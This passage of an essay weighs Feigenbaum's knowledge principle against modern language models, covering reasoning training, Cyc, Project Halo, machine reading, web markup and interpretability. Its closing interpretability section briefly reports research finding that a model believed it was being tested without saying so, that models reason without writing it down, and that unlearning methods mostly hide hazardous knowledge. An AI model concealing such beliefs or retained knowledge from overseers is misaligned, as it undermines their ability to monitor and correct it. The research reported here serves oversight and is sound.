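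Another experiment by Thapa and colleagues changed the models' reasoning without changing their knowledge. They started each model's answer with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. A medical model trained on the MedReason dataset fell from 50.4 percent correct to 24.4 percent, while o4-mini's score barely changed. So even in medicine, Feigenbaum's chosen field, knowledge is not enough if a model can't recover from a bad start.

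### Training a model to reason

The best evidence against putting knowledge so far ahead of reasoning comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes how it took a language model that had finished its general training and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model tried each problem 16 times. A program checked the final answers and gave no guidance on how to reach them. Each attempt then received an advantage,

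*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's own reward. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right attempts get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, but supplied no worked solutions.

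The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. As its accuracy improved, the model began to write longer answers, check its steps and try other approaches. Learning to present answers properly may explain some of the improvement, but it could hardly account for a fivefold increase.

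The base model had been trained on an enormous amount of text and still failed most of the problems, and the rewards added almost no information about mathematics beyond which of its own attempts had worked. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning methods matter little. Feigenbaum could count habits such as checking one's work as heuristics, and therefore as knowledge, but these habits are useful in any field, and his principle is about knowledge of a particular field. The training did depend on the mathematics already in the model, since a model with none would never have produced a right answer to reward.

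*Knowledge or Reasoning?* reports a similar but smaller effect with a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. The model averaged 40.5 percent on mathematical benchmarks at the start, 51.9 percent after imitating worked solutions, and 61.7 percent after reinforcement learning instead. In medicine, imitation helped at least as much as reinforcement learning and added more medical knowledge, which fits the idea that the relative importance of knowledge and reasoning depends on the field.

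Knowledge and reasoning also differ in how much they benefit from a larger model. Training takes roughly 6*pt* calculations, where *p* is the number of parameters and *t* the number of tokens of training text, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets. At a given budget, the best models for factual questions were larger, while the best for writing code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning, were trained on more text. The difference remained when they compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant training text. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that mathematics benefits more from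 additional text and question answering more from additional parameters, though one of its question-answering benchmarks consists largely of reasoning puzzles. Feigenbaum was probably right that knowledge takes up most of an intelligent system, but the space it takes up is a poor measure of how much it matters.

### Knowledge that nobody can read

Feigenbaum's claim that knowledge must be symbolic has held up least well. Language models store knowledge in numerical weights, yet they answer medical questions and solve competition problems. According to the Computer History Museum, Feigenbaum accepted at the 2018 meeting that statistical methods had succeeded at recognition and translation. He still thought that constructing a scientific theory was a purely symbolic task that needed "deep thinking".

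Reasoning models partly support Feigenbaum's view, since they write their steps in words and mathematical notation. But a person cannot inspect the knowledge behind those steps. In DENDRAL, a chemist who found a false rule could change it, whereas Huang and colleagues could not directly edit their model's knowledge of anatomy to correct it. Symbolic knowledge is therefore easier to check and repair, but a machine can perform well without it.

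### "Knowledge almost all the way down"

In 2018, Feigenbaum went further than he had in the essay. According to the Computer History Museum, he told a meeting not to believe in artificial general intelligence because "There is no such thing." He recalled that Allen Newell had called him a proponent of the "Big Switch Theory" of intelligence, in which the mind has no general method and switches from one special skill to another. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had built the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply a single method to many kinds of problem.

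Feigenbaum found support in what Doug Lenat had just said about Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Cyc's general theorem prover was so slow that Lenat's team had turned it off and relied on some 1,200 specialized inference engines. This is evidence against using one all-purpose method, but it doesn't support the view that simple reasoning is enough. Lenat said that separating what Cyc knew from how it reasoned had made it faster by seven or eight orders of magnitude. He also admitted that his team had been wrong to assume at the start that they knew enough about efficient reasoning.

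When a historian asked whether the denial of general intelligence was a matter of principle, Feigenbaum called it an empirical observation. He adapted the joke about the world resting on turtles, saying that it is "knowledge almost all the way down" until one reaches Aristotle and a few basic rules of inference. He then asked whether there were any general problem solvers.

By any ordinary meaning of the phrase, there now are. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.7 percent of Thapa and colleagues' medical questions, and OpenAI used a general-purpose model to disprove Erdős's conjecture. Specialized training does not always improve results. Llama 3.1, a small general-purpose model, scored 51.6 percent on the medical questions with only a prompt to reason step by step. It scored 50.4 percent after medical training on MedReason, though training on a better dataset raised its score to 56.1 percent.

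Feigenbaum could answer that these models are general because they have absorbed knowledge of nearly every field, so the big switch is somewhere inside them. Nobody has built what the General Problem Solver was meant to be, a powerful method that works almost anywhere with very little knowledge. If the models' generality came mainly from a method of reasoning, training them to reason in one field should make them better in others. The small model that went from mathematics to medicine did worse, which supports Feigenbaum's view. But DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model it had learned from, is good at both.

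## Getting the knowledge: hand encoding, reading and the web

If knowledge is the bottleneck in building intelligent machines, AI needs an efficient way to acquire it. Feigenbaum thought in 2003 that the field still had none, and he called this gap the "missing science". Researchers had known about the bottleneck for more than twenty years, and many turned to machine learning to get around it. At first they expected programs to learn symbolic concepts, as Meta-DENDRAL had, but research then moved toward statistics. Feigenbaum grants that this work helped create data mining but says it had "essentially no impact" on building large knowledge bases.

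Cyc was the largest attempt to encode knowledge by hand. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe how the project's staff decided what to write down. They picked random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. Suppose a text says that a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. A machine can work this out only if it knows that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then made each fact as general as they could while keeping it usually true (animals have heads), and added facts that nobody would bother to state, such as that two horses don't share a head.

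By 2023 Cyc held tens of millions of these assertions, which had taken about 2,000 person-years of work over four decades. That is a respectable rate of at least 10,000 assertions per person-year. But when Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent.

Feigenbaum admired Cyc but complained that computer scientists had left most of the encoding to graduates in philosophy, religion and other subjects. He expected a machine to pass Turing's test using knowledge like Cyc's, but language models later passed it without a hand-built knowledge base. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because it was a closed system.

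### Learning from textbooks

Feigenbaum's second challenge was to have a machine build most of its knowledge base by reading. People would first choose a field, such as molecular biology, and encode a novice's understanding of it from a respected elementary textbook. They would then write software to read the next textbook and add what it learned to this kernel. The software could ask about sentences it failed to understand, and people could supply a missed concept or correct a mistake. But human intervention could account for no more than 10 percent of the symbolic structures in the knowledge base, a limit Feigenbaum equates with building it about ten times faster.

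For a finished knowledge base of 100,000 structures, the limit allows people to supply 10,000, but the essay does not make clear whether the kernel counts toward that number. If the kernel has 10,000 structures and does count, nobody may correct anything once the reading begins. If it doesn't count, people may supply another 10,000, for a total of 20,000, and the reduction in hand encoding is fivefold instead of tenfold.

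Counting structures also leaves out the time people spend checking the machine's work. At Cyc's rate of roughly five assertions an hour, encoding all 100,000 by hand would take 20,000 hours, and encoding 10,000 would take 2,000. If checking each of the other 90,000 took two minutes, that would add 3,000 hours. The whole project would then take 5,000 hours, only four times faster than encoding everything by hand.

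The order of reading matters too, because advanced books assume what elementary ones teach. Feigenbaum treats this as a problem of designing an education, but unlike teachers, the designers can look "inside the black box" at any time to see what the system has learned. He would measure progress by performance, first at the level of a college major, then a master's degree, then a doctorate, and finally in the Feigenbaum test.

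A machine that got this far would next have to keep up with new research, with less human help than before. Feigenbaum proposed checking this with an extended test, in which the machine takes the Feigenbaum test twice, "biannually" (presumably meaning every two years), and has to pass once in four years. This rule is oddly lenient, because a machine could pass the first time, learn nothing for two years, fail the second time and still succeed. Two attempts also give a weak machine more chances to be lucky. The machine in the earlier calculation that had a 48 percent chance of passing a 20-round test would have a 73 percent chance of passing at least one of two. Requiring a pass both times would fix both problems.

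### Project Halo and the attempts at machine reading

In 2007 Feigenbaum was still calling for programs that would learn chemistry by reading about it. By then the best-funded work on textbook knowledge was probably Project Halo, sponsored by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan. Its long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences. In a pilot project, three teams each encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook by hand, at about $10,000 a page. Their systems answered between 30 and 50 percent of questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The knowledge base of the team led by Cycorp, called Cyc, was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the extra knowledge gave no measurable advantage. Feigenbaum stressed knowledge of the field in question, and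 most of what Cyc contained was not chemistry, so this result is only limited evidence against his view.

In the next stage, scientists replaced the specialists in knowledge engineering. Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010), in *Project Halo Update*, describe AURA, software that let a biologist draw a concept as a diagram of linked parts and then turned the diagram into logic. They cite Feigenbaum's essay and say that AURA provides an essential component for meeting the textbook challenge. But they deliberately left out a component for reading, because they did not expect any automatic method to capture textbooks in enough detail to answer exam questions.

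AURA's results depended heavily on the subject and on who did the encoding. Using knowledge bases built by scientists who had worked closely with the developers, it answered 47 percent of new biology questions but only 18 percent of new chemistry questions. The chemist had fitted the knowledge too closely to a set of practice questions, and AURA could not represent step-by-step procedures. A team of three biologists in India later encoded the same 44 pages of biology and reached 75 percent on the same questions. People still had to rewrite every question in simplified English and describe any diagrams in words.

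Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* reports that the cost of encoding fell to $100 a page. That hundredfold saving would be far more than Feigenbaum had asked for, and it would have come without any machine reading. But the biologists in India seem to have spent around 360 hours encoding their 44 pages, or about eight hours a page. At $100 a page, that is roughly $12 an hour, so the figure can't cover much beyond the encoders' time.

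Other groups did try to make machines read. In 2007 Ken Barker and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Halo, connected existing language software to existing reasoning software and ran the combined system on about 80 short texts about the human heart. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner at Carnegie Mellon University, started in 2010 and read the web continuously. Its designers gave it a list of categories and relations with a few examples of each. NELL looked for phrases that often appeared around the examples, used those phrases to find more examples, and repeated the process. After 67 days it had collected about 242,000 statements, and its designers estimated that 74 percent were correct.

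A weakness of this method is that one mistake can produce others. NELL once classified internet cookies as baked goods. Because people delete both cookies and files, it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. Feigenbaum had allowed for people to correct such misunderstandings, but they would also have to find any other false beliefs that each one had already helped produce.

The approach changed during the Aristo project at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Paul Allen also founded. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) presents the project as a step toward Reddy's challenge of reading a chapter and answering the questions at the end. Aristo combined several programs that answered each question independently. Early versions relied on text search, statistics, and rules and facts that software had extracted from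 sentences. One program broke sentences into short statements and looked for the answer that these statements linked best to the question. Later versions added language models trained on large amounts of general text and then on science questions.

In 2016 the best AI system scored 59.3 percent on a set of eighth-grade science questions. In 2019 Aristo scored 91.6 percent on a different set, from New York's state exam, and Clark and colleagues say that language models contributed most to its performance. The exam was much easier than Halo's, and Aristo attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which are about a quarter of the eighth-grade total, but it answered them in their original wording. Its designers had stopped trying to encode the knowledge in symbols, yet most of its remaining errors still came from a lack of knowledge, which fits Feigenbaum's emphasis on knowledge.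 When Clark and colleagues examined 30 of these errors, they found that Aristo had retrieved no sentence supporting the right answer in 57 percent of them, and had found good support but chosen wrongly in only 13 percent.

### The web as a knowledge base

The third challenge was to distil a huge knowledge base from the World Wide Web and so reduce the cost of knowledge engineering by "many orders of magnitude". Feigenbaum preferred to call it a Grand Vision because he had no test for success. The web contained much of what people knew, but in a form that reasoning programs of the time could not use. A page might include the sentence "Methane contains carbon", whereas these programs needed something like *(methane, contains element, carbon)*.

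His plan followed the Semantic Web, a project supported by the US government, the European Union and the web's standards body. Specialists would build ontologies to define terms such as "element" and the relations between them, and software would help them merge ontologies from different places. The owners of web pages would mark up their own text. XML, a general format for labeling parts of a document, was the foundation. RDF expressed statements as triples like the one about methane, and DAML+OIL added a language for ontologies. Programs that Feigenbaum called "semantics scrapers" would collect the markup and merge it into one knowledge base, and human editors would check the result.

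The division of labor is clever because it spreads the encoding across millions of people who already know their subjects. It also depends on those people being honest and doing careful extra work for somebody else's benefit. Feigenbaum wrote that we would know "within the next decade" whether the plan worked.

By 2013 markup was spreading quickly, though not for the purpose Feigenbaum had in mind. DAML+OIL had developed into OWL, which became a web standard in 2004 and found users in specialist fields such as medicine, but most site owners ignored it. In 2011 the big search engines introduced Schema.org, a simple shared vocabulary for things like products, recipes and events, and site owners adopted it because it could make their search results more prominent. By the early 2020s the Web Data Commons project was finding structured data on about half the pages in a large public copy of the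 web. So site owners will add markup if they benefit from it, but they mostly record prices, ratings and opening hours, not the knowledge a machine would need to pass a test in astrophysics.

### Learning by prediction

Language models get knowledge from much the same books and web pages, but nobody marks up the text or encodes it as rules. During training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is

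loss = −ln *p*(actual next token | text so far).

When a passage reads "methane consists of hydrogen and carbon," the model's loss on "carbon" is about 4.6 if it gave that word a probability of 1 percent, and about 0.7 if it gave 50 percent. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The model learns that methane contains carbon because the fact helps it predict text.

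| | Feigenbaum's plan | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chosen textbooks, new research, marked-up web pages | Vast collections of web pages, books and code |
| Form | Terms, relations and rules | Numerical weights |
| Human labor | Encode a kernel, answer queries, correct errors | Collect and filter text, later write or grade answers |
| Order of reading | Elementary texts first | Mostly mixed together |
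| Inspection | Read the structures | Partial, with special tools |
| Correction | Edit the faulty structure | Train again, with possible side effects |
| Updating | Read new publications | Train again, or look things up when answering |

The difference is greatest in the human labor row. People supply none of a language model's weights directly, so their share is far below Feigenbaum's 10 percent, though his limit applied to symbolic structures, which a language model doesn't have. The training text took an enormous amount of human work, but its writers had already done that work for other reasons. Feigenbaum's plan has the advantage in the last three rows. Looking things up helps with updating, as when CaBot searches medical papers, but the knowledge it finds stays outside the weights.

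Feigenbaum described the change at the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting. When his group went to a doctor for knowledge, he said, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust." The bar was a doctor's expertise and rules of good judgment in one package, and the dust was the hundred thousand labeled examples that a neural network needed, such as one that had learned to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. He said his group's expert system for lung disease had about 400 rules and drew on some 215 cases. Peter Friedland, another pioneer at the meeting, pointed out that 215 labels alone would not have been enough, and that each case came with the doctor's explanation.

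The gold metaphor fits the image classifiers of 2018 better than it fits language models. A medical textbook contains many explanations and rules of judgment, and a language model trained on it takes those in too. Training on worked solutions goes further. Although another machine wrote them, the thousand reasoned answers that raised a small model's medical scores by more than six points were closer to gold bars than to gold dust.

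### The case for data and the replies to it

Three researchers at Google, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued against hand-built knowledge in their 2009 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They observed that speech recognition and translation had advanced fastest because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, leaving many examples to learn from. With enough data, simple models tended to beat elaborate ones. They doubted that ontologies could cover the enormous number of rarely used concepts, since each takes effort to formalize and few people need it. They thought a machine would do better to learn meaning from the text people already write.

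Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a broader argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech and vision, he wrote, researchers had built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but progress then leveled off, and search and learning, two methods that could use more computing power, overtook this approach. Sutton objects to people putting knowledge in by hand but does not deny that a machine needs it, so someone could accept both his lesson and Feigenbaum's claim that knowledge matters most. But Sutton ranks search, a form of reasoning, alongside learning, and Feigenbaum would not have done so.

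Lenat and Marcus reply that text leaves out what everybody knows. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe finds millions of pages on related questions but none on that one, because nobody needs to say it. In 2023 ChatGPT got a version of this question wrong. It also gave them contradictory answers about Romeo, first that he commits suicide and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. This is a good objection to any plan for learning from text, including Feigenbaum's, unless the hand-built kernel contains the missing common sense. It is weaker against language models than it first appears, because a model can infer things that no single page states. Mistakes by the chatbots of 2023 are also little evidence about the models of late 2026.

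Lenat and Marcus propose a hybrid rather than a return to encoding everything by hand. Cyc would check a language model's answers and generate billions of commonsense statements for the model to train on, while the model would translate English into Cyc's logical language. The translation still needed work. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its answer had the date touching the object.

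Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic that shows more clearly what explicit knowledge could add. Statistics had linked mutations to diseases, but many of the links were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One such chain led from a mutation through a gene, a protein and several further steps to early bone loss. A chain often predicted something else about the patient, such as a raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the records. Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often this worked.

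Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, tested another kind of hybrid and reported figures. They started with a medical knowledge graph, a network of concepts and relations that experts curated over many years. Their software followed paths of one to three links, such as from a rare lung disease to high blood pressure in the lungs to a treatment. A language model turned each path into an exam question about a patient, and a stronger model wrote out the reasoning. The team then trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 24,000 of these questions. Like Feigenbaum, they compare this to a student working up from the foundational chapters of a textbook.

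The trained model beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Dedhia and colleagues' own benchmark of 3,675 questions. But the benchmark came from the same graph as the training questions. Although they removed questions with identical paths, they deliberately allowed parts of paths to overlap. They also let their model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, while o3 and Gemini got one attempt. Training also improved QwQ's scores on outside medical benchmarks, which is better evidence.

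It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the graph, because Gemini models wrote the questions and the reasoning. In one published example, the path ends at nitric oxide, which is not among the answers, and the correct choice is a different drug, sildenafil. The graph supplied a topic and a line of thought, but at least some of the medical knowledge came from a model that had learned from ordinary text.

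### Looking inside the black box

Feigenbaum hoped to see what a machine had learned, which assumed that its knowledge would be symbolic. Explanations built from readable symbols can still be hard to follow. In the Halo pilot, Cyc could justify every answer it got right. The chemists who graded it could find the chemistry in its justifications if they looked, but they complained that it was buried under trivial steps.

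With language models, researchers first have to work out what the numbers mean. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a team for this. Its long-term aim was to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into parts people can interpret. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had moved much of its effort to safety work likely to pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason was urgency. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. The team now also has to explain why a model misbehaved in a particular case, which takes more than knowing that the model contains a fact.

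Some newer tools come close to what Feigenbaum wanted, at least in form. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in English and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first copy to include it. The results revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training does not directly reward accuracy, so researchers still have to check the descriptions by other means. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, are more hopeful about reading the network itself. They find that many of its individual units have roles a person can describe concisely.

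Correcting a model is harder than inspecting it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An editor can quickly delete an assertion from Cyc, though Cyc may still be able to infer it from the remaining assertions.
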